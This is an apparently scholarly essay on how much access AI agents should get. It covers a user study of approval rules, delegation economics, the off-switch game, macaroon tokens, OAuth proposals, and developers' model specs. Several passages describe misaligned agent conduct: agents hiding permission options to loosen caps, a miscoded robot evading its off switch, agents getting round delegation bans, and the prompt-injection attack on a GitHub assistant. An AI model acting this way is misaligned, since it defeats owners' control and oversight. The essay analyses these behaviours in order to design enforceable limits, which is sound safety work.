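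One group approved or denied every action. A second group had an automated reviewer that either allowed an action or referred it to the user. A third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

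| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remains statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants completed nearly all the required actions in every group, and the rules did not reliably save time compared with case-by-case approval.

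Most of the rules participants wrote left the decision to the user at the time of the action. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions triggered prompts, and users approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so users had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran. "Never" rules blocked 31 actions.

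It is unclear why this group approved so much more than the others. Tiredness probably isn't the reason, because people who judged every action saw more prompts and approved less often. Selection could explain part of the difference, since the strictest participants had chosen "never" and so did not see some of the prompts. But 31 of the 35 chose "ask" for spending, and 19 of them approved $12 of travel insurance they had not requested. Counting the other four as refusals still gives an approval rate of 54%, compared with 35% in the case-by-case group. People may relax once they have set rules, but the study cannot test this. Participants in this group felt just as much in control as those in the other groups.

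Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random but then recruited more people only for the rule-writing group because it was small, so assignment was not fully random. In the original random sample, the differences were larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, but only 16 of the 94 people wrote rules. The comparison with automated review is also easy to misinterpret, because the reviewer could not block anything and referred all seven overreach actions to the user. People therefore made every one of those decisions in both comparison groups. Case-by-case approval is not a high standard either. In an Anthropic study with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

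The day was also a simulation in which nobody could lose money or data, and the overreach was often mild. In the case-by-case group, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. Some participants may have wanted the insurance, in which case approving it was no failure of oversight. The clearer finding is that "ask" only postpones the decision, even though it looks like a cautious compromise between "allow" and "never".

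### Rules that nobody could have written

The remedy for each of these failures depends on whether a patient and well-informed author could have written the right rule beforehand. Someone could have written a better rule than GitHub's old default, but nobody tried. Whoever wrote the three-step job could also have known exactly what each step needed, because the steps and triggering events were all in the file, but had no way to express it. Granite provides one. An allow-rule for all of Python is simply a badly written rule.

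Better drafting does not help when the right permission depends on something that has not happened yet, such as which of the GitHub assistant's 50 repositories will have a failing build next week. The rule's author also cannot read the agent's steps beforehand because, as Christodorescu and colleagues note, an agent in effect composes a new program for each task. The author must either cover every likely task, which grants too much, or cover only a few, which leads to approval prompts and then exceptions. One alternative is to have a model draft the rule once the task is known.

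Yan's categories contain both kinds of difficulty. The day's tasks required the assistant to delete a duplicate itinerary but not the old timesheet, so no single answer for "delete something" was right. A narrower rule about duplicates would have worked, though few people would think of it before seeing the case. In the private information category, both actions were overreach, and "never" would have blocked them without stopping anything the tasks required, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

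### Coarse limits around uncertain tasks

Someone writing rules in advance may know what no task should be allowed to do, even if they can't predict what a task will need. Parkinson and colleagues use this knowledge in their scheme of envelopes and budgets to set ceilings, which are combinations of permissions that the agent may never hold. One ceiling, which they take from Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", prevents an agent from combining these three things in one session: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change things.

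Suppose the GitHub assistant has read strangers' issues on a public repository and then opened a private repository. If it asks for permission to post a public comment, the enforcer refuses. Because an agent keeps what it has read, the enforcer counts all access the agent has held since the session began, including access it has given up. The count resets only when the session ends and the system discards the agent's context. This rule would have stopped the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated, without the owner having to foresee the attack or the task.

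The coarse limit can also hold when the finer settings are wrong. One such setting is how much of the agent's budget each extra permission uses. Badly chosen amounts would block useful work or leave the agent with more access than it needs, but they would not let it exceed the coarse limit.

This protection can block legitimate tasks. A maintainer may reasonably want the assistant to answer a stranger's bug report after consulting private code, but that task needs all three things the ceiling keeps apart. The ceiling also depends on correct labels. If someone wrongly labels a tool as having no outside connection, the enforcer will permit the forbidden combination. Saltzer and Schroeder saw this danger in rules that list exclusions. Parkinson and colleagues have not yet tested how well the scheme works in practice.

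The 16 "never" rules from Yan's participants blocked 11 required actions along with the 31 overreach actions. An organisation that sees many agents at work is better placed than a single user to judge which prohibitions are worth keeping despite the required actions they block, and Parkinson and colleagues have its security staff set the permission ceiling.

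## When does it pay to give a better-informed agent discretion?

Security staff can forbid the worst combinations of permissions without knowing what users will ask of an agent. Someone still has to choose a scope for each task, and the agent often knows more about the task than its owner does. For example, the GitHub assistant has read the build logs and its owner has not. Economists call this a delegation problem. A division manager knows the division better than head office does but may want to spend more, so head office has to decide how much discretion to grant. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, trace the formal problem to work by Bengt Holmström in 1977. The principal, such as the owner or head office, has to grant some discretion to benefit from what the agent knows, but the agent can use that discretion to get more of what it wants.

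### One decision under four arrangements

Suppose the right amount of access for a task is a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means reading one repository and 1 means writing to all fifty. Every value is equally likely, and only the agent sees which one is right. The agent wants b more than the right amount, perhaps because extra access makes it more likely to finish the task. The principal knows b. The principal's loss is the square of the difference between the access the agent takes and the right amount, so a shortfall is as bad as an equal excess, and doubling the error quadruples the loss.

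A principal who decides alone does best by choosing 0.5. The expected loss is then the variance of a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

With full discretion, the agent always takes b too much, and the loss is b². This is better than the principal deciding alone if b is below 0.289, the standard deviation of the right amount. Full discretion is therefore better if the agent's bias is smaller than the principal's own typical error. The same rule holds for any distribution of the right amount, as long as the bias is constant and the loss is the squared error.

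The agent could instead report what it has seen and leave the decision to the principal. But the principal can't rely on exact reports if the agent pursues its own interests. If the principal took them at face value, an agent that saw 0.5 would report 0.5 + b, and the principal would learn to discount its reports. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the agent in effect reports only a range that contains the right amount. When b is 0.1, it can credibly report only whether the right amount is above or below 0.3. The principal then picks the middle of the range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. An agent that sees exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. An agent that sees less prefers 0.15 and one that sees more prefers 0.65, so neither has a reason to lie.

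The same reasoning gives the general formula. At each boundary, the agent must be indifferent between the middles of the two neighbouring ranges, so each range has to be 4b longer than the one below it. With N ranges, the shortest has length 1/N − 2b(N−1), which is positive only if 2N(N−1)b is below 1. The right amount falls in a range of length L with probability L, and the average squared error there is L²/12. Adding up L³/12 over all the ranges gives an expected loss of 1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3, where N is the largest whole number that keeps 2N(N−1)b below 1. Once b reaches 1/4, only one range is possible. The agent then cannot credibly reveal anything, as Krishna and Morgan (2004) point out in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment*, so the principal might as well decide alone.

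The principal can also let the agent choose freely up to a cap, and the best cap is 1 − b. The agent chooses the cap whenever the right amount is between 1 − 2b and 1, and the midpoint of that range, 1 − b, is what the principal would choose if it knew only that. Below the cap, the loss is b², as with full discretion. At the cap, the right amount is at most b away in either direction, and the average loss is b²/3. The agent is below the cap with probability 1 − 2b and at the cap with probability 2b, so the expected loss is b² − 4b³/3. This holds for b up to 1/2, where the cap is 0.5 and the agent always chooses it.

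| Arrangement | Expected loss | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal decides alone | 1/12 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Agent advises, principal decides | 1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Agent has full discretion | b² | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Agent has discretion up to 1 − b | b² − 4b³/3 | 0.0087 | 0.054 |

With the small bias, capped and full discretion do about equally well, and both are much better than advice. With the large bias, full discretion is worse than none, but capped discretion still cuts the loss from deciding alone by about a third.

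In this model, full discretion is better than advice whenever advice reveals anything, because N is then at least 2 and the second term of the advice formula is already at least b², the loss from full discretion. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) concludes more generally that a principal should hand control to a better-informed agent rather than ask for its advice, unless their interests conflict too much relative to the principal's uncertainty.

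### Why the cap has to come from outside

The principal can set the cap without knowing anything about the present task. It needs to know only what tasks are possible and how biased the agent is. An owner who fixes an envelope in advance, as in Parkinson and colleagues' scheme, is in the same position.

However, the agent must not be able to move the cap. An agent with a bias of 0.3 would raise the cap until it had no effect. The principal's loss would then rise from 0.054 to 0.090, which is more than the loss from granting no discretion.

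A simple cap is the best restriction in a fairly wide range of cases. According to Ball and Gao, Holmström proved that the principal should permit an unbroken interval of actions in the model above, and Melumad and Shibano found in 1991 that this remains true unless the bias varies strongly with the right action. When it does, the principal should permit only two actions. In *Optimal delegation* (2008), Alonso and Matouschek show that an interval is best when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Their earlier paper, *Relational delegation* (2007), shows that when the bias is small, a threshold is best for any smooth distribution of the right action. Krishna and Morgan find that the principal should impose a cap even when it can pay the agent to behave.

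An agent can also shift the cap indirectly if the principal depends on it to learn what the options are. Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, study a principal that can permit only actions it knows about and an agent that can tell it about others. If the agent wants more than the principal does, its best strategy is to reveal the extreme options and hide the moderate ones around the principal's best cap. The principal must then choose between a cap that is too tight and one that is too loose.

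With a bias of 0.3, their formula implies that the agent should hide every option between about 0.45 and 0.95. The principal is then just willing to permit 0.95 along with everything up to 0.45. The principal's loss rises from 0.054 to 0.078, which is almost as high as if it decided alone. Similarly, a software agent whose owner asks which permissions exist might mention read-only access and full administrator rights but leave out a token limited to one repository.

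This trick fails if the owner already knows about the option at the best cap, so an owner should get the list of permissions from the service's documentation, not from the agent. If the owner lists permitted actions, the agent has to reveal an overlooked option before using it, whereas a list of only forbidden actions lets the agent use the option without mentioning it. Auster and Pavoni also find that both sides can benefit if the agent may propose further options after seeing the task, although the agent then has a reason to hold some back at first.

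The principal also has to keep to the arrangement. If it used the agent's choices to work out the right amount and then imposed that amount instead, the agent would adjust its choices in anticipation, and they would again serve only as advice. Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An enforcer makes commitment easy because it applies the same limit every time. Dessein's result is a poor argument against giving a person an emergency stop, because these models leave out emergencies.

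### When advice is better than discretion

The case against advice depends on the agent's willingness to misreport how much access it should have. If the agent wanted extra access but always reported the right amount, the principal would choose that amount every time, and the loss would be zero. Advice would then be better than any kind of discretion, except for the time the principal spends reading reports and deciding. With a bias of 0.1, capped discretion would still be better if that time counted as a loss of more than 0.0087 per decision.

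Whether a language model shades its reports this way therefore matters, and an owner can test it by comparing the access an agent says it needs with the access the task turns out to require. Even a strategic agent's advice can be useful. Deimen and Szalay (2017) study an expert who chooses what to learn before advising. An expert with the power to decide learns only what serves its own choice. One who must persuade someone else knows that one-sided research will carry less weight, and in some settings gathers information that is equally useful to both, which makes advice better than delegation. A mediator can also help. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) find that direct negotiation does as well as a neutral mediator only when the conflict of interest is small, and that a good mediator filters what it passes on and adds noise.

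In all these models, the agent has the information that the principal lacks, but with AI agents the reverse is often true. An assistant may know which file would fix the build but not whether the file's owner minds sharing it with a contractor. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game between a robot and a human. The robot's only goal is to benefit the human, so it has no bias, but it does not know what its intended action is worth to the human. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

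If the human always decides correctly, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is fairly confident that the action is good. The human will stop the action only if it is harmful, and the robot wants to avoid harmful actions too, so it has a reason to leave its off switch working.

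For example, suppose an action is worth +2 with probability 0.8 and −3 with probability 0.2. Acting without asking is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.0 on average. Asking a perfect approver is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, because the approver blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

Now suppose the approver allows every good action but catches only 13.6% of the bad ones, which is how often paid testers stopped dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Asking is then worth 1.6 − 0.2 × 0.864 × 3, or about 1.08, so the benefit of asking falls from 0.6 to 0.08. If the approver also refused slightly more than 5% of the good actions, the agent would do better not to ask.

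Asking a weak approver does not make a very harmful action acceptable. If the bad outcome were worth −30 instead of −3, acting without asking would be worth −4.4 and asking this approver about −3.6. The owner would do better to forbid the action, for a value of 0, or to find an approver that catches nearly all the bad cases.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a human who makes mistakes. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the benefit of waiting for the human's decision is σ²r − |μ|c, where r measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises, and c is the probability that the human overrides what the robot would have done. Waiting is worthwhile when the robot is very unsure and the human is discerning, but not when the robot has good reason to be confident and the human decides almost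 at random. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

In their main example of an imperfect human, mistakes occur mostly when little is at stake. Anthropic's testers approved clearly dangerous commands, so they do not fit this example. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the earlier assumptions to allow for any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

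An agent will ask often enough only if it judges its own uncertainty correctly. In the example above, an agent that put the probability of harm at 1% instead of 20% would expect to gain only 0.03 from asking a perfect approver. If interrupting the approver reduced the payoff by 0.05, the agent would go ahead without asking, even though the true expected gain from asking was 0.6. Making the agent as uncertain as possible would not solve this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that excessive uncertainty makes an agent defer more but also makes it less useful, and that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

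### Should an agent follow an order it thinks is mistaken?

People also give orders without waiting for the agent to ask, and some of these orders are mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and may either follow it or do something else. The robot does not know what the human wants but can learn about it from the orders, which are usually good and sometimes mistaken.

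"Should Robots Be Obedient?" defines the "autonomy advantage" as the extra value a robot produces compared with following every order. If the robot has a correct model of the human and makes the best use of it, this advantage is never negative, and it is positive if and only if the robot sometimes disobeys. As the robot learns more, it eventually follows only the orders that are right. The less reliable the human is, the more the robot can eventually gain, but it also learns more slowly because the orders are less informative.

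The result can reverse if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. In simulations, robots with missing features in their models disobeyed too often, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Similarly, an assistant with no concept of confidentiality might be told not to copy code from a private repository, even though the code would fix the build. Obeying would look to it like just a worse way to fix the build, so it might treat the order as a mistake. Robots in the simulations whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

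Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it checks whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its only evidence about what the human wants. Under the inference method they recommend, a robot with the right features almost always would have. If the robot would often have disobeyed, it should keep following orders. In the simulations, this improved results for robots with missing features and did not worsen them for the others.

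"Should Robots Be Obedient?" concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. This advice suits decisions about what an agent may access particularly well, because obeying a mistaken refusal usually only delays a task, while nobody can undo the exposure of a private repository.

An assistant cannot always learn what people want by watching what they do, even if they never make mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that there is a limit to how certain an assistant can become in such cases. Suppose an owner has only ever let an assistant use public repositories. The owner may want the private ones left alone or may not have needed them yet. If using the public repositories was the best choice in either case, the assistant learns nothing about the private ones no matter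 how often it observes that choice, so it has to ask.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The delegation model takes the agent's bias as known, but the owner of an AI agent has to estimate it from tests. A moderate error in the estimate adds little to the loss. A principal who thinks the bias is 0.1 sets the cap at 0.9. If the bias is really 0.3, the loss is 0.063, compared with 0.054 under the right cap and 0.083 if the principal decides alone. But if the agent is so biased that it always takes as much as the 0.9 cap allows, the loss is 0.243.

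A cautious principal could set the cap at 0.5, the amount it would have chosen itself. The principal then does no worse than if it decided alone, however strongly the agent is biased toward too much access. If the bias is only 0.1, the loss is 0.046, so the agent's knowledge still helps somewhat. An owner who chooses a default scope and lets the agent narrow it freely is using much the same arrangement.

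A principal might also try to learn an agent's bias by offering a choice of terms. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows that this is not worthwhile if the principal's utility is sufficiently concave, which roughly means that larger errors do disproportionately more harm. In that case, the principal should set the same cap for every agent.

Squared error on a scale from 0 to 1 also can't represent disasters, because it never exceeds 1. Suppose that access above 0.9 includes the right to delete repositories, and that each time the agent takes such access there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss of 100. With a bias of 0.1 and full discretion, the agent goes above 0.9 in a fifth of its tasks. This adds 0.02 to the expected loss, which makes full discretion about as bad as advice. If the possible loss were 1,000, the expected loss under full discretion would be 0.21, far more than from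 deciding alone. A cap of 0.9 keeps the expected loss at 0.0087 in both cases. Excluding the potentially disastrous actions matters much more here than fine-tuning the agent's choice among the rest.

The agent may also be wrong about the task. If it misjudges the right amount by a random error with standard deviation s, and doesn't adjust for that error, the expected loss from full discretion is b² + s². With a bias b of 0.1, full discretion is still better than deciding without the agent as long as s is below about 0.27. The calculation does not cover prompt injection, because an attacker chooses the size and direction of the error.

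Some agents must make an effort to learn which action is right. Ball and Gao find that discretion can encourage this effort, since an agent with no choice has no use for the information. The principal may even benefit from forbidding the action an uninformed agent would pick, while allowing actions on either side of it. Similarly, an owner might refuse to grant a standard set of permissions, so that the agent has to inspect the task before asking for a smaller or larger set. It is unclear whether a language model would respond to this incentive as a human manager would.

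The most serious failure is an error in the agent's goals that the agent does not allow for. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the off-switch result protects only against the kinds of error the robot considers possible. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value the risky action has. In one case in ten, a programming error has reversed a sign in the robot's description of the human's goals, so the robot values the −50 outcome at +54. It then takes the risky action whatever the human orders. The error therefore leads to the −50 outcome 5% of the time, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the human can gain in all the other cases together.

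Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty robot expects to do better by ignoring it. If programmers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the human can order the safe action, then shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gives an expected value of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a way to avoid the switch, it does so, and the expected value becomes negative again.

Carey also shows how a robot could pass the test that Milli and colleagues propose and still be dangerous. Suppose the robot cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one when it acts for itself. While the human is choosing the good action, the robot predicts every choice correctly, as far as it can tell. An assistant that treated archiving a repository and deleting it as the same operation could pass a trial period this way.

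Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The robot must also have no incentive to remove or avoid it. A cap enforced outside the model has the same advantage.

However, the owner should choose the cap differently if the agent might have the wrong goal. A cap of 1 − b gives the best average result when the agent's bias is small and known, but an agent with a reversed goal would pick the worst action available. If it could choose any action between 0 and 0.9, the owner's average loss would be 0.52, only slightly less than the 0.58 with the full range from 0 to 1. An owner who cannot rule out such an agent should permit only actions whose worst outcome is tolerable, even if this excludes some that would be useful on average.

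## Who in a chain of principals may widen an agent's scope?

The delegation models have one principal and one agent, so the principal sets the cap. A deployed agent usually has several principals: the company that developed the model, the business that deploys it with its own tools and credentials, and the user. The agent may also start sub-agents to do part of the work on its instructions. These parties can disagree about how wide the agent's scope should be.

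### Nobody can pass on more than they hold

*Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a delegation chain as a sequence in which one actor grants another a subset of its authority. For example, suppose a software company owns 50 repositories and lets an engineer write to ten of them. The engineer lets a coding assistant write to one of the ten to repair a build. The assistant then starts a sub-agent to study the build logs and gives it read access to those logs only.

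A request for another permission therefore has to go up the chain to someone who holds that permission and may pass it on. The engineer can grant the assistant access to another of the engineer's ten repositories, but only someone who controls access for the whole company can grant access to one of the other forty. An agent that widens its own scope within an envelope follows the same rule, because the owner granted everything inside the envelope when setting it.

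Some agents get their authority from more than one principal. An airline's customer cannot issue refunds, but the airline's assistant may be able to because the airline has given it permission, so the assistant's scope is not a subset of the customer's. Surapani and colleagues note that a business may expose tools that a particular user has no right to use. The airline must therefore decide which refunds a customer may trigger, or its assistant becomes a confused deputy.

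Bucci and colleagues call lending someone a password impersonation, not delegation. The lender cannot withdraw access without changing the password, and the logs do not show who used it. In a proper delegation, the giver can revoke each grant separately and trace each use to the person who received it. Suppose Alice delegates to Bob, Bob to Carol, and Carol to Dave. If Dave misuses the permission, Alice holds Bob responsible, Bob holds Carol responsible, and Carol holds Dave responsible, so Alice does not need to know who Dave is.

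### Tokens that any holder can narrow

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that enforces this rule mathematically. The token relies on a keyed hash, a function H that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or recover the key from the code.

A service that holds a secret key K creates a macaroon by computing s₀ = H(K, identifier) and gives the holder the identifier and s₀. To restrict the token to one repository, the holder computes s₁ = H(s₀, "repository = website") and passes on the identifier, the restriction and s₁, but not s₀. The recipient can add "read only" by computing s₂ = H(s₁, "read only"). When someone presents the resulting token, the service uses K to recompute s₀, s₁ and s₂ in order, then checks that s₂ matches the presented value and that the request meets both restrictions.

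Any holder can narrow a macaroon without contacting the service, because the last code is the key used to compute the code for the next restriction. A recipient cannot remove a restriction, because that would require the earlier code. Only the service, or someone who still has a broader version, can provide wider access.

Narrowing a credential limits what the recipient can do, but not what the party that narrowed it can do. If a coding assistant creates a read-only macaroon for its sub-agent, the assistant still has the original. An agent that promises to use only a narrowed copy has given up no access unless an enforcer outside the model holds the original instead.

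A macaroon can also carry a restriction that only a third party can satisfy, such as "valid only with proof of a manager's approval". The company could give the assistant a macaroon for a sensitive repository with this restriction. The assistant can use it only after the manager approves, but the company made the grant earlier and left only the last step to the manager.

### Proposals for the user to sign

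Most online services handle delegation with OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards, is receiving proposals to adapt OAuth to agents. These proposals, called Internet-Drafts, have no official standing and expire after six months unless their authors replace them.

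OAuth assumes that a user approves a fixed list of permissions just after asking for something. In an example from Chen and colleagues, Alice asks an assistant on Monday to help plan a Saturday picnic. The assistant reads Alice's calendar, checks the weather and looks for parks. On Tuesday it asks for permission to book a park and to write to the calendar. The request lists both permissions without mentioning the picnic, and Alice can only grant or deny it. Alice may mistake it for phishing, or approve it without learning which park the assistant chose or whether there is a fee.

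Chen and colleagues distinguish a general permission to book parks from proof that Alice agreed to book a specific park for her picnic, on a specific date, for $25. They argue that some high-impact actions need such proof before they take effect. They also want Alice to be able to revoke every permission connected with the picnic by canceling it, but OAuth has no standard method for this.

In *Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026), the agent drafts the scope and the user approves it. In the paper's example, a user says, "Add something cheap to cart on Nov 11 night". The agent turns this into a policy that an enforcer can run and sends it to an authorisation server. The server checks who the user and the agent are, then displays the proposed operation on a page that the agent does not control. The operation would let the agent add items under $50 to the cart during the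 11 November promotion, until 23:59. If the user approves, the server registers the policy and issues a token containing a signed record of what the user saw and did. The shop checks the agent's actions against the policy.

Liu and colleagues treat the language model as untrusted, so it may propose a scope but not authorise one. However, the user approves a sentence while the shop enforces code, and in the paper's example the two differ. The sentence covers only adding items to a cart, but the code allows any transaction of up to $50, so taken literally it would also permit one purchase or even twenty. "Night" also means midnight to 6 a.m. in one place and a deadline of 23:59 in another. These are only illustrations, but Liu and colleagues do not specify how the server should ensure that its sentence matches the policy.

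The record is meant to settle later disputes about what the user originally said. But the agent's request leaves out the user's words, and attaching a reference to them is optional. Without that reference, the record proves what the user approved but not what the user asked for.

When an agent wants to delegate to a sub-agent, the server must confirm that the original token allows delegation, that the new scope is strictly narrower, and that the sub-agent is what it claims to be. The server then signs a new entry in the chain so that agents cannot forge entries themselves. The server can easily check that one list of permissions is shorter than another, but comparing two freely written policies is harder, and Liu and colleagues suggest using prepared templates or a policy engine for this.

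Bucci and colleagues would object to tokens that forbid delegation, because an agent can get around the ban by sharing its secret with a sub-agent or forwarding the sub-agent's requests as its own. Either way, the logs no longer show who did what, and sharing the secret may expose more than the one permission the sub-agent needs. They would instead let the agent delegate a narrow permission openly. Their objection is a good reason not to rely on the ban for security, though a company may still want to know when an agent ignores it.

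South, Marro and colleagues proposed a related system of three tokens in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third states what this agent may do for this user. A service can then recognise that an agent is acting under delegated authority, which it cannot do if the agent uses the user's login. Liu, Zhu and colleagues have since proposed combining records of consent with delegation across several agents in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026).

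### What developers tell their models

Tokens determine what an agent can do. Developers also publish documents describing how their models should treat each principal, and they train the models to follow those documents. This training affects whether an agent tries to exceed its scope.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions in a "chain of command". Root rules come only from the document, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules set by OpenAI come next, followed by instructions from developers (the businesses and programmers who build on the model) and then instructions from users. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher instruction gives it to them, so an agent cannot gain permission just by reading or writing that it has permission.

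The 2025 edition also tells the model to settle an "agreed-upon scope of autonomy" with the people it works for before it starts a long task. The scope covers which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop for approval.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. A new passage bars the model from getting around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden work or acting indirectly. The model must also support people's attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down.

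The new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec moves the rule on side effects from root level to user level. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news article from 日本時事新聞, reports that the model needs explicit, specific permission for side effects that burden the user far more than the request implies, or that harm others beyond what social norms accept. A general instruction to "do whatever it takes" should therefore not be enough.

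Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (the businesses that deploy Claude) and users. Claude usually trusts them in that order, but the ranking is not strict, because operators may not turn Claude against its users' basic interests. Within Anthropic's limits, an operator can restrict what Claude does, unlock behaviour that is off by default, and decide how much of this users may change. It can also give users more trust, up to its own level.

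The asymmetry between narrowing and widening applies to instructions as well as tokens. Under the constitution, Claude should be more cautious about instructions that unlock behaviour than about instructions to be more careful. Suppose an operator has allowed swearing, and a user's message contains text that claims to come from the operator and forbids it. Claude can comply, because it would stop swearing if the user asked. If the text claimed to permit something the operator had not allowed, Claude would need a reason to believe it came from the operator.

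Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, but the two companies agree about most cases of scope. Both put the deploying business above the user within limits, and neither lets a model treat text from a tool as orders. However, both companies' documents only instruct a model and do not enforce these limits. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect its document.

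### A user asks for what the business has forbidden

Suppose a company lets its support staff use an agent to look up customer records but forbids exporting them. An employee asks for an export of 5,000 records for an urgent audit. Only the company, or someone it has authorized to do so, can lift the ban.

The agent can refuse the export, do any permitted part of the work and offer to pass the request to someone who can decide. Anthropic's constitution also says Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. The agent should not lift the ban by assuming the company would make an exception for an audit. OpenAI's new text, which Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal,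 not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. An agent therefore cannot justify extra access by the good that access would do.

The company may instead have said nothing about exports. An agent can reasonably guess which topics a business would want it to discuss or what tone to use. But permissions follow the principle of fail-safe defaults, so if the company is silent, the agent does not have permission.

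The company can also set limits that don't depend on the agent's obedience. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) notes that administrators can choose which outside services their users may connect to Claude. If the administrator has not allowed a file-sharing service, neither the employee nor the agent can connect it.

A user has more authority to narrow the scope a company has set for an agent than to widen it. If an engineer tells the assistant to leave a settings file alone, the assistant should do so without consulting the company. However, an instruction that sounds like a restriction can remove a safeguard. If a user tells the assistant not to write to the log, the company can no longer see the assistant's other actions, so the user needs the company's agreement.

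### A sub-agent needs a permission its parent lacks

The sub-agent studying the build logs might trace the fault to a shared library in a repository that neither it nor the assistant can read. The assistant cannot grant this access. The sub-agent can report what it found and stop, and the assistant can look for another repair or ask the engineer for access. If the engineer does not have access either, the request goes to the company.

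An engineer who does have access to the repository could grant it to the assistant, which would pass it on, or directly to the sub-agent. Even with a direct grant, the assistant can learn what is in the repository, because it writes the sub-agent's instructions and reads its results. Its authority therefore grows even though its own permissions stay the same. The engineer should judge either request as if the whole group of agents were asking.

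The same applies to ceilings. One sub-agent could read strangers' issues, another could read private code and a third could post public comments. No single sub-agent would have the forbidden combination, but the group would if its members could exchange messages. An enforcer would have to count their access together. Surapani and colleagues include limits on aggregated access among the main unresolved problems in agent authorisation.

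The assistant might also find another agent in the company that can already read the library and ask it for the contents. OpenAI's new passage on indirect action covers this if the assistant is trying to get around a refusal. But asking a colleague's agent an ordinary question is legitimate, so the other agent's enforcer has to check whether the person behind the request is allowed to see the answer.

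Approvals can also become distorted as they are passed down. If the assistant tells the sub-agent that the engineer has approved, the sub-agent has no other evidence of the approval. When an agent relays an approval it had no authority to give, Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to treat the message as a report that someone approved. That report may be enough for access to one log file, but the sub-agent should look for the original approval before deleting anything.

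### A document says that access has been approved

An agent preparing a database migration may read on an internal page that the security team has approved access to the live database. The page does not widen the agent's scope, whoever wrote it. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping a record of who passed authority to whom, and a separate record of where each piece of text came from. Because the page belongs in the record of text sources, it can't substitute for an approval in the record of authority.

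The page may still be accurate. If the security team did approve the access, it can issue a token or change the agent's scope, and the enforcer will then allow the connection. If the enforcer blocks the connection, the agent can quote the page to the team and ask for confirmation. While it waits, the agent can prepare the migration on a test copy if it already has access to one.

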